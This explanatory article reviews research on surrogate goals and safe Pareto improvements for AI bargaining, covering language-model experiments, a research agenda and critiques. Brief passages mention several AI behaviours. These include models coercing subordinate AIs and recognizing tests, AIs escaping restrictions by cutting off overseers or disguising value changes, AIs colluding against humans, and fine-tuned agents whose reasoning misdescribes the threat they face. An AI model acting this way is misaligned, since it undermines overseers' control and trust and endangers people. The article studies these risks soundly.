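Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 101 such scenarios from a list of topics that ran from shoplifting to military coups. People then reviewed each scenario twice and corrected most of them.

The models' ordinary behaviour was awkward to copy. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which makes the task trivial, because a model that refuses every threat already treats them all alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from their training text, in which someone who makes an odd threat, such as baking nine extremely salty loaves of bread, probably has some reason to think the other person would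 mind.

They therefore wrote a long standard prompt that instructs the model to serve only its user, to ignore threats that don't harm the user, and to give in when a credible threat would do overwhelming harm. With this prompt, the models' responses varied enough to be worth matching. But the prompt partly created the behaviour that the experiment copies, and a model deployed without that prompt might have a much simpler default.

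### Putting everything in one prompt

The simplest of the four methods adds a second set of instructions to the standard prompt. These explain what a surrogate goal is and tell the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 as identical to the threatener spending $1,000 to hurt the user. They also include short examples of surrogate threats, ordinary threats and texts without threats.

The list doesn't include example answers, although they are a standard way to teach a language model a task. A model should give in to a surrogate threat as often as it gives in to the matching default threat, and that rate varies between models, so different models would need different examples. If a model gives in to some default threat a quarter of the time, one might have to show it four answers to the surrogate version, only one of which is to give in.

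The single prompt also contains conflicting instructions. Under the standard instructions, the model should ignore harmless threats, such as an agent's threat to waste its own resources on useless actions. A threat to burn money is of this kind. The added instructions are supposed to take precedence, but the model has to track both sets and work out which applies. This may be one reason the method did badly.

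### Detecting, translating and answering separately

The second method splits the task among three separate queries to a model:

1. Does the text contain a threat by someone to burn their own money? To decide, the model checks whether there is a coercive threat at all, whether it involves literally burning money, and whose money it is.
2. If so, rewrite the text with as few changes as possible, so that the threatener spends the same amount on a more natural threat.
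3. Answer the rewritten text using only the standard prompt. If the first query found no surrogate threat, answer the original text instead.

In ScamCo's case, the second query should change the threat to burn money back into a threat to spread rumours about the restaurant. The third query then contains no reference to burning money or surrogate goals. If detection and translation were perfect, the model would give in to surrogate threats as often as to default threats, because it would be answering the same text.

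A model could also go through the same steps in one long piece of reasoning, but then this guarantee would no longer hold. The original threat would still be in its context, the text it takes into account when it answers. If that text shows that the threatener will only burn money, the model may be less likely to give in. Mentioning surrogate goals could also lead it to answer in the style of a game theory textbook, which might change its decision.

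The third method is the same, except that Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned the translation model, GPT-3.5. This means they trained it further on examples of inputs and desired outputs, in this case pairs of surrogate and default threats from 71 scenarios. They kept the other 30 scenarios for testing.

Both versions require a natural threat to translate back to, which the scenarios make fairly easy to find. David knows about the possible rumours and their cost before ScamCo calls, so the default threat is already in the text. If a stranger simply threatened to burn $10,000, the translator would have to guess what else the stranger could have done with the money. A translator that guessed too high would make the agent easier to extort.

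### Training the model to respond alike

The fourth method trains the whole response into the model. Ideally, training would adjust the model until its probability of giving in to each surrogate threat matched its original probability of giving in to the default threat. But OpenAI's training service accepted only examples of text, not target probabilities. The probability is also impractical to compute when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the reasoning could go far too many ways. Training on answers without reasoning worked poorly.

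Oesterheld and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3.5 on samples and compared three sources for them. First, they collected GPT-3.5's own answers to default threats and trained it to give those answers to the matching surrogate threats. For example, when ScamCo threatened to burn money, the training answer might discuss the damage that rumours would do to the restaurant. This worked surprisingly well, although they had thought it might confuse the model. However, the agent's written reasoning may concern a threat that nobody made, which is a drawback for anyone supervising it.

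The second source was GPT-4's answers to default threats. The third was GPT-4's answers to surrogate threats under the single prompt, which discuss surrogate goals openly. GPT-4 may give in to a particular threat more or less often than GPT-3.5 does, so Oesterheld and colleagues discarded some of GPT-4's answers to match GPT-3.5's rate. Suppose GPT-3.5 gives in to a default threat 20% of the time, and GPT-4 does so in 8 of 20 answers. Keeping all 12 refusals and only 3 of the 8 concessions brings GPT-4's rate to 20%. If one model always gave in to a threat and the other never did, no usable answers to that threat would remain. The researchers then discarded more answers so that every source supplied the same number.

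In each case, they trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. The training data also included refusals of pointless threats, as well as default threats so that the model's responses to those would stay the same.

### Measuring the match

For each scenario, let p be the probability that the original model gives in to the default threat, and q the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure is the average of (q − p)² over all scenarios. Comparing overall rates would be too lenient, because opposite changes in different scenarios can cancel out. If the original model gave in 20% of the time in one scenario and 80% in another, and the modified model gave in 80% and 20% of the time, both would have an overall rate of 50%, but the squared difference would be 0.36 in each scenario.

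Nobody can observe p and q directly, so Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each threat. Chance alone then makes the observed rates differ. If p and q are both 0.5, the squared difference between the observed rates is 0.025 on average, which would suggest a gap of about 16 percentage points where there is none. To correct for this, they subtract an estimate of the noise:

(q̂ − p̂)² − s_q²/n − s_p²/n.

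Here q̂ and p̂ are the observed rates, s_q² and s_p² are the sample variances of the answers, and n is the number of samples. If a model gives in to one threat 12 times out of 20 and to the other 9 times out of 20, the estimate is 0.0225 − 0.0257, or about −0.003. A real squared difference can't be negative, but the estimates are correct on average, and averaging over many scenarios removes most of the noise.

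An average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points, which could still matter to a threatener. In the earlier dispute over an asset, suppose the agent gave in to surrogate threats 57% of the time instead of 60%. The threatener would then switch only if the surrogate threat cost less than about 72, instead of 100.

The average can also hide exceptions. A gap of 32 points in one scenario out of 101, with no gap in the others, would give the same 0.001. A threatener in that scenario would have good reason to ignore the surrogate goal.

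### Which methods worked

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Effect on default threats | Change outside threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single prompt** | Much the worst | Substantial | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
| **Three steps** | Close second | None detected | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | None detected | About 9% |

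The three-step method beat the single prompt whether or not it used a fine-tuned translator. The figures for changes outside threats are approximate because Oesterheld and colleagues calculated them as square roots of average squared differences.

The comparison between the two best methods is less clear than the table suggests. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and the three-step results for that model are unreliable because it refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable responses. The translation step requires a model to write out a realistic threat, which a model trained to avoid harmful content may well refuse to do. If it refused the nastiest threats most often, the remaining 55 scenarios aren't representative. The evidence that both methods outperform the single prompt is stronger, since the ranking was the same across the models tested.

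GPT-3.5 did better when it was trained on its own answers than on GPT-4's answers to the same kind of threat. This is a little surprising, since developers often train weaker models on the output of stronger ones. The goal here was to preserve how GPT-3.5 already responded to threats, and training on its own answers probably changed that less.

The single prompt also changed how models responded to default threats, although those responses were supposed to stay the same. If some threateners overlook the surrogate goal, the agent may therefore be more or less willing to give in to them than its owner intended. The three-step and fine-tuned models generally handled pointless threats well, while the effect of the single prompt on such threats varied from model to model.

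### Side effects

An agent that responds to threats of burning money might also protect money when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for this with 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn for other reasons. The danger was accidental in 950 of them, and in the other 266 somebody planned to burn the money, often as performance art. Some scenarios were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with money in it.

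The three-step method did best here because its first query usually finds no surrogate threat in such texts, and the model then answers exactly as before. The remaining 1–5% change presumably comes mostly from false alarms. The change of about 9% occurred in fine-tuned models that also received the surrogate-goal prompt. Oesterheld and colleagues think the change of over 10% under the single prompt without written reasoning would be unacceptable in most circumstances.

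These figures don't show which way the behaviour changed. An agent that became too eager to save banknotes could have the same squared difference as one that became too careless about them, although only the first wastes its owner's resources on the surrogate goal. Accidents also make up 78% of the scenarios, so the average could hide a larger change in the cases where someone burns money on purpose.

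Oesterheld and colleagues also checked whether the methods made models worse at unrelated work. They tested the models on general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems, 164 programming tasks and 654 questions about common falsehoods. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the first three. The single prompt sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, mainly because the model seemed to refuse more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's. The prompt also made a few models' answers less truthful.

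In a final test, Oesterheld and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with statements that express particular traits, such as a desire for power or a willingness to defer to experts. Agreement hardly changed under any method, although GPT-4 refused to answer far more often under the single prompt. This result is weaker than it sounds because only 197 of the 2,200 statements were answered by every combination of model and method and could be compared, leaving none for two of the 22 traits.

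Overall, they favour the three-step method. It handles surrogate threats nearly as well as fine-tuning does and interferes least with the model's other behaviour, though it needs at least two queries for every text, even one without a threat.

### An experiment without an opponent

The experiment tests only how the target of a threat responds. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote the threats in advance, so no threatener had to choose between threatening to burn money and threatening to attack the user, or be convinced that the surrogate goal was real. A model could respond identically to both kinds of threat and still face only default threats. They suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

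An opponent could also look for weaknesses that fixed scenarios don't reveal. It might try hundreds of wordings until it found one that the translator turned into an unusually frightening threat. It would then get more from the surrogate threat than from any threat it could really have made.

The models could only give in or ignore the threat. A real agent might make a counteroffer or write to the police, and the three-step method would then need another step to adapt that response to the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a default threat may also involve a third party whom burning money would not affect. It isn't obvious then what it would mean to respond to the surrogate threat in the same way as to the default one.

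Oesterheld and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and did their fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before the paper came out. Nobody appears to have published a replication with models from 2026. Newer models would probably follow the single prompt more accurately, and may translate threats better. But they may also infer sooner that burning money does the user no harm. It would be harder to prevent that inference in an agent that remembers a long negotiation than in a model that answers one question at a time.

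*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* provides some newer evidence about the threatener's side. It tested how AI models in charge of other AIs deal with subordinates that won't comply. Describing the AIs as manager and subordinate, instead of as peers, led to high levels of coercion from every model except Anthropic's. It also made the models more likely to recognize that they were in a test, so they might behave differently outside tests. The study suggests that AI agents may make threats without being told to, but not that they would accept a harmless substitute for the threats they prefer.

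### Do models understand safe Pareto improvements?

In these experiments, people chose the surrogate goal and arranged for the model to act on it. A model that negotiates or gives advice on its own would have to recognize when an SPI is useful and avoid commitments that make one impossible. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test for several kinds of failure. The examples in the table are illustrations based on disputes described earlier.

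| Failure | How it might look |
|---|---|
| Endorsing a commitment that rules out SPIs | A company asks for instructions for its negotiating agent, and the model drafts an irrevocable demand for 60%. |
| Not suggesting an SPI when one is clearly advisable | Two countries are about to risk war over a desert, and the model never mentions sending leaders instead of armies. |
| Misunderstanding the definition | The model says that ordering both commissions to yield is an SPI, although a country that would have won the desert loses by it. |
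| Reasoning badly about incentives | The model rejects a renegotiation clause for fear of higher demands, although the other side's code rules them out. |
| Overconfidence | The model treats foreknowledge independence as an established requirement, although researchers disagree about it. |
| Failing to investigate | The model has time and a search tool, but commits to a demand before it looks for alternatives. |

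The first of these counts as a failure even if the user asked for the commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models first in ordinary conversations, then in negotiations conducted through subagents, and finally in more elaborate simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

It can be hard to tell a failure from a reasonable objection. For example, a model that advises the bandits not to disarm has a good argument if the merchant could respond by ordering the caravan to resist. DiGiovanni therefore wants to count only unambiguous mistakes, such as a refusal based on a misunderstanding of the other side's incentives. This makes the tests fairer, but it leaves out many of the most important questions about SPIs, which are still open. He expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

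There are few results so far. DiGiovanni says current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, but he calls this evidence anecdotal and says the models help with some tasks. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the group has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and is building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs. The group says a staff shortage has slowed the work.

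*Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* introduces a guide to the next round of tests, including a rough account of which mistakes are unambiguously bad. The code is in a private repository that collaborators can ask to join. Until outsiders can run the tests, they have to rely on a group that already favours SPIs to judge what counts as a mistake.

The benchmark will cover research tasks as well as basic comprehension. For example, a model might have to find where a long document confuses two notions of what an agent would have done without an SPI, separate serious objections from merely plausible ones, or repair an error in a theorem. Some tasks use unpublished results, so a model can't recall the answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to keep the benchmark internal for now, partly because training on it might improve models' general conceptual reasoning, which could also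 have harmful uses.

In the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a reader asked how tests of current AIs could be relevant to the bargaining of much more powerful ones. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for dangerous ones, and that he saw no reason the method would work less well for this problem. The agenda, though, says it is unclear how well the evidence will transfer. A more capable model may well stop making mistakes about the definition of an SPI, but it might still make irrevocable demands when a user asks for them, because that habit could come from how developers train models to follow instructions.

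If the tests find failures, the group wants to try giving models reading material about SPIs as one remedy. The surrogate-goal experiment is a reason for caution, since a prompt that explained the idea at length worked worse than the other methods. In its agenda, the group also warns that training models to avoid harmful commitments could have unwanted effects, such as making them put off commitments that would have helped an SPI succeed.

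## The case for and against working on this now

Baumann and his colleagues began working on surrogate goals to prevent suffering risks (s-risks), which are futures with suffering on a vast scale. According to its *Research* page, the Center on Long-Term Risk aims to reduce such risks from powerful AI, and in 2024 its main worry was that AI systems in conflict would deliberately create suffering.

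An AI that cares about people would hate to see them suffer, so anyone who wants to extort it has a reason to threaten to cause suffering, perhaps on as large a scale as they can manage. If the AI refuses and the threatener follows through, the result could be worse than extinction. Baumann calls such threats an important form of "agential" s-risk, meaning one that an agent brings about on purpose.

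He thought it would be better to prevent threats altogether, but nobody knew how to do that reliably. In the earlier dispute over an asset, the surrogate goal stopped no threats and changed no payments, but it reduced harm by an average of 400 units. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering cares about that reduction and hardly at all about who gets the asset. They can also recommend surrogate goals to both sides, since the goals favour neither.

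Baumann's wider work covers dangers that surrogate goals can't address. In 2020 he and David Althaus wrote about malevolent actors, such as dictators with sadistic traits. A sadist won't accept a harmless substitute because he wants the harm itself.

### From one section to an agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for technical and political ways to avoid conflict between very powerful AI systems. It drew on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics and machine learning. The center says that one section discussed surrogate goals and that the agenda still influences its priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements.

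SPIs took time to become a major programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its *2025 Plans* devoted most of the group's research effort to experiments with language models. In February 2026, the group held a workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely. Outside attendees urged the group to clarify more of the concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. It published the SPI agenda two months later.

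The programme is still small. Of the Center on Long-Term Risk's eight research fellows in the summer of 2026, one worked on SPIs and six on the personas that language models adopt. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) featured a seminar on SPIs in March, but this is weak evidence of independent support because the speaker, Nathaniel Sauerberg, is a former fellow of the Center.

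### Would capable AIs use SPIs anyway?

AIs that could fight a catastrophic war may also be clever enough to avoid it. Since an SPI leaves every party at least as well off, they might find and adopt one without help from today's researchers. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, has named a broader version of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", which is that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with each other.

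The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts much of this objection. Its 2026 agenda says that AIs will probably use SPIs by default, and DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, expects AIs to be better placed than people to use them, partly because AIs can make stronger commitments. The group's case for the work is that AIs might still not use SPIs, and that a conflict could then do a lot of harm.

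The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) gives reasons AIs might be able to fight before they can avoid fighting. When several AIs are gaining power at once, it may be dangerous to be the first to adopt tools for cooperation. Some ways of proving a commitment or revealing private information may also take too much computation. Even AIs that can do both may fail to coordinate, or may prefer conflict.

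According to the article, work on conflict would be redundant if it were both sufficient and necessary to make AIs try to do what their overseers want in order to prevent conflict the overseers wouldn't endorse. It is doubtful that this is sufficient, because a well-meaning AI could still lock in a way of bargaining that its overseers would later regret. It may not be necessary either, since changes to training might make even a misaligned AI less prone to conflict.

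The value of this work depends heavily on the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance of a dispute that would be catastrophic without an SPI, and a 90% chance that the AIs would use one without help. Research that prevented 1 in 50 of the remaining failures would avert a catastrophe with probability 1 in 10,000. That could easily justify a few salaries if the catastrophe is large enough. If the chances were instead 0.5% and 99%, the same research would avert a catastrophe with probability 1 in 1,000,000. According to the 2022 article, people were likely to disagree mainly about such quantities, but it gives no estimates of them.

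### Losing the option or the incentive

The 2026 agenda's main reason to act early is to avoid lock-out, where an early decision prevents the later use of an SPI. The agenda calls it implementation lock-out when an AI can no longer carry out an SPI, even if everyone else would agree to it, and incentive lock-out when the AI still can but some party no longer has a reason to take part.

The agenda's example of the first is a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. Developers might reasonably adopt this rule to keep the AI under control. But if a war between AIs then killed all humans, a surviving AI that faced further threats couldn't adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. This would still matter after human extinction, because the surviving AIs could create suffering on a vast scale.

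The proposed remedy is an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. The agenda describes the added risk as minimal. This depends on the AI applying the exception honestly. An AI that wanted to escape its restrictions might cut off communication with its overseers or pass off some other change as a surrogate goal. Developers might avoid the problem by having the AI respond to surrogate threats as a matter of policy, without changing its values, though threateners may find a policy harder to verify.

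Incentive lock-out can happen without any rule against SPIs. In the earlier territorial game, suppose a developer trains Aliceland's AI to get the best results it can, and the AI learns to insist on 60 whenever a simulated contest has replaced war, but to ask for 50 otherwise. If Bobbesia also asks for 50, it gets 50 by staying out of the SPI and only 40 by joining, so it has good reason to refuse the simulated contest.

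Timing can have the same effect. If surrogate goals work only when adopted before other bargaining commitments, an AI that makes those commitments first may lose the chance to use one. But if SPIs are harder to arrange once another party has moved, an AI can also lose the chance by waiting. Advising AIs not to commit too early is therefore risky until researchers know which danger is greater.

### What the 2026 agenda proposes

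Besides testing current models, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study when agents have reason to take part in SPIs, and to collect scenarios in which early decisions cause lock-out. It hopes to turn these scenarios into a short checklist for developers and AIs, but may drop the checklist if most of the danger comes from something like a general commitment race, which a checklist would do little to stop.

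The group also wants to persuade technical staff at AI companies, many of whom may never have heard of program games. For now, it would ask them only to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. One suggestion is to include good explanations of SPIs in training data. SPIs might also come too late, after a conflict has begun, but the agenda covers this less because asking companies to prioritize SPIs would be more controversial.

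Finally, the agenda includes preparing to hand some of the research to AI assistants. The two expected bottlenecks are knowing which tasks researchers can trust an AI to do, since conceptual arguments are hard to check, and giving the AI suitable examples and tools. One plan is to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle mistakes.

The group isn't very worried that a misaligned AI would sabotage this work, because SPIs would benefit that AI too. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an AI could still steer researchers towards the SPI that favours its own side.

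### The risk of making things worse

The agenda concentrates on clear mistakes and leaves models' broader bargaining habits alone, partly because attempts to prevent lock-out could have large harmful side effects. If the tests of current models are less informative than hoped, the group plans to shift effort to the conceptual work and automation.

If AIs will probably use SPIs anyway, the side effects of intervening are more worrying. If 90% of AIs would use SPIs by default, a change to training that gets 2% of the remaining AIs to use them raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points. But if the same change stops 0.3% of the 90% from using them, the loss is 0.27 points, which outweighs the gain.

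The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes a separate line of work on tools for judging whether the group's interventions, including SPIs, would reduce s-risks or make things worse.

### Other ways to reduce conflict

SPIs compete for attention with several other approaches, each of which depends on something different.

| Approach | What it requires | Where it can fail |
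|---|---|---|
| **Safe Pareto improvements** | Each side trusts that joining won't lead the other to demand more | The parties adopt none in time, or can't agree on one |
| **Fewer threats, through refusal** | Threateners learn of the refusal before they commit | Some commit too early and carry out their threats |
| **Less spite** | Developers can influence what an AI comes to want | AIs without spite can still make incompatible demands |
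| **Better information** | Each side can prove what it knows at an acceptable cost | Both know all the payoffs but not who will give way |
| **Agreed norms of fairness** | Both sides use the same norm and the same starting point | They follow different norms, or one ignores the norm |

A shared norm of fairness, when it works, is better than an SPI. In the dispute over a successor AI's values, an even split would have given each side 50, while the contest without a doomsday device was worth only 20 to each. But if the two sides hold different norms and have no SPI, they are back at −200. An SPI is therefore most useful as insurance in case other methods fail.

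The 2026 agenda argues that SPIs also avoid two side effects of other attempts to reduce conflict. Some lead the parties to raise their demands, which makes clashes more likely, and others lead one party to lower its demands, which makes it easier to exploit. For example, an AI trained to be generous may fight less but lose more to a ruthless rival. The agenda claims that SPIs leave demands unchanged, but only with all else equal. The mere prospect of an SPI can change demands, as it did for the merchant who sent out a defiant caravan.

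The methods can also support each other. Reducing spite makes threateners more willing to accept a harmless substitute, and better information makes it easier to verify that demands haven't changed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 article proposes teaching AIs to correct for human biases that impede cooperation, such as the mistaken belief that one side's gain is always the other's loss. An AI that mistook this belief for its users' preferences might reject deals they would have welcomed.

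### Doubts about the priority

Some people think catastrophic conflict between AIs is too unlikely to deserve much attention, and there is some historical evidence for this view. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a major war. But a few such cases can't rule out a rare disaster, and AIs may be able to bind themselves by rewriting their own code, which those leaders couldn't do.

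Others think the work is premature or too narrow. One reader of the 2026 agenda wrote that too few people work on the basic problems of AI alignment to explore every interesting idea, and wished its researchers would choose something more clearly useful. DiGiovanni replied that he hadn't expected the agenda to persuade readers who didn't already share the group's priorities. His description is fair, but the agenda gives outsiders little reason to prefer SPIs to other work.

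Kovařík's view carries more weight because he has worked on the subject. He wrote that he had thought about SPIs a lot but always prioritized other research because he couldn't find good enough ways to make progress. He suggested that the agenda list concrete scenarios in which SPIs ought to help. Waiting also makes more sense if AI assistants will soon be good at conceptual research, and the agenda leaves its less urgent questions for them. The case for working now is strongest for the narrower question of which current decisions could cause lock-out.

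Another worry is that an SPI protects the parties who bargain, and humans may not be among them. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledged in 2022 that better cooperation between AIs could help them collude against humans. Two AIs that both wanted to take power from humans would be more dangerous if they didn't weaken each other by fighting. People who mainly fear an AI takeover could therefore see some SPIs as harmful, even though the same SPIs might appeal to those who worry most about threats being carried out.

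The focus on the distant future is also open to question. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's own publications, considers how to act when nobody can say whether an option will do more good or harm in the long run. It is by Sylvester Kollin and the three researchers who developed renegotiation programs, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé. In one version of their proposal, you set aside everyone for whom you have no idea which option is better, and decide by the effects on everyone else. They argue that this favours helping people in the near term. A drawback is that their approach can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, though they offer a way to stop an agent from losing out because of such cycles.

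The paper doesn't single out SPIs, but its argument would apply to them if nobody could tell whether the research helps or harms the beings it is meant to protect. A defender could reply that SPIs are an unusually good bet under such uncertainty, because they leave no party worse off whatever the original strategies were. But that guarantee covers only the parties to an SPI already in place, not the effects of research aimed at getting AI companies to prepare for one.
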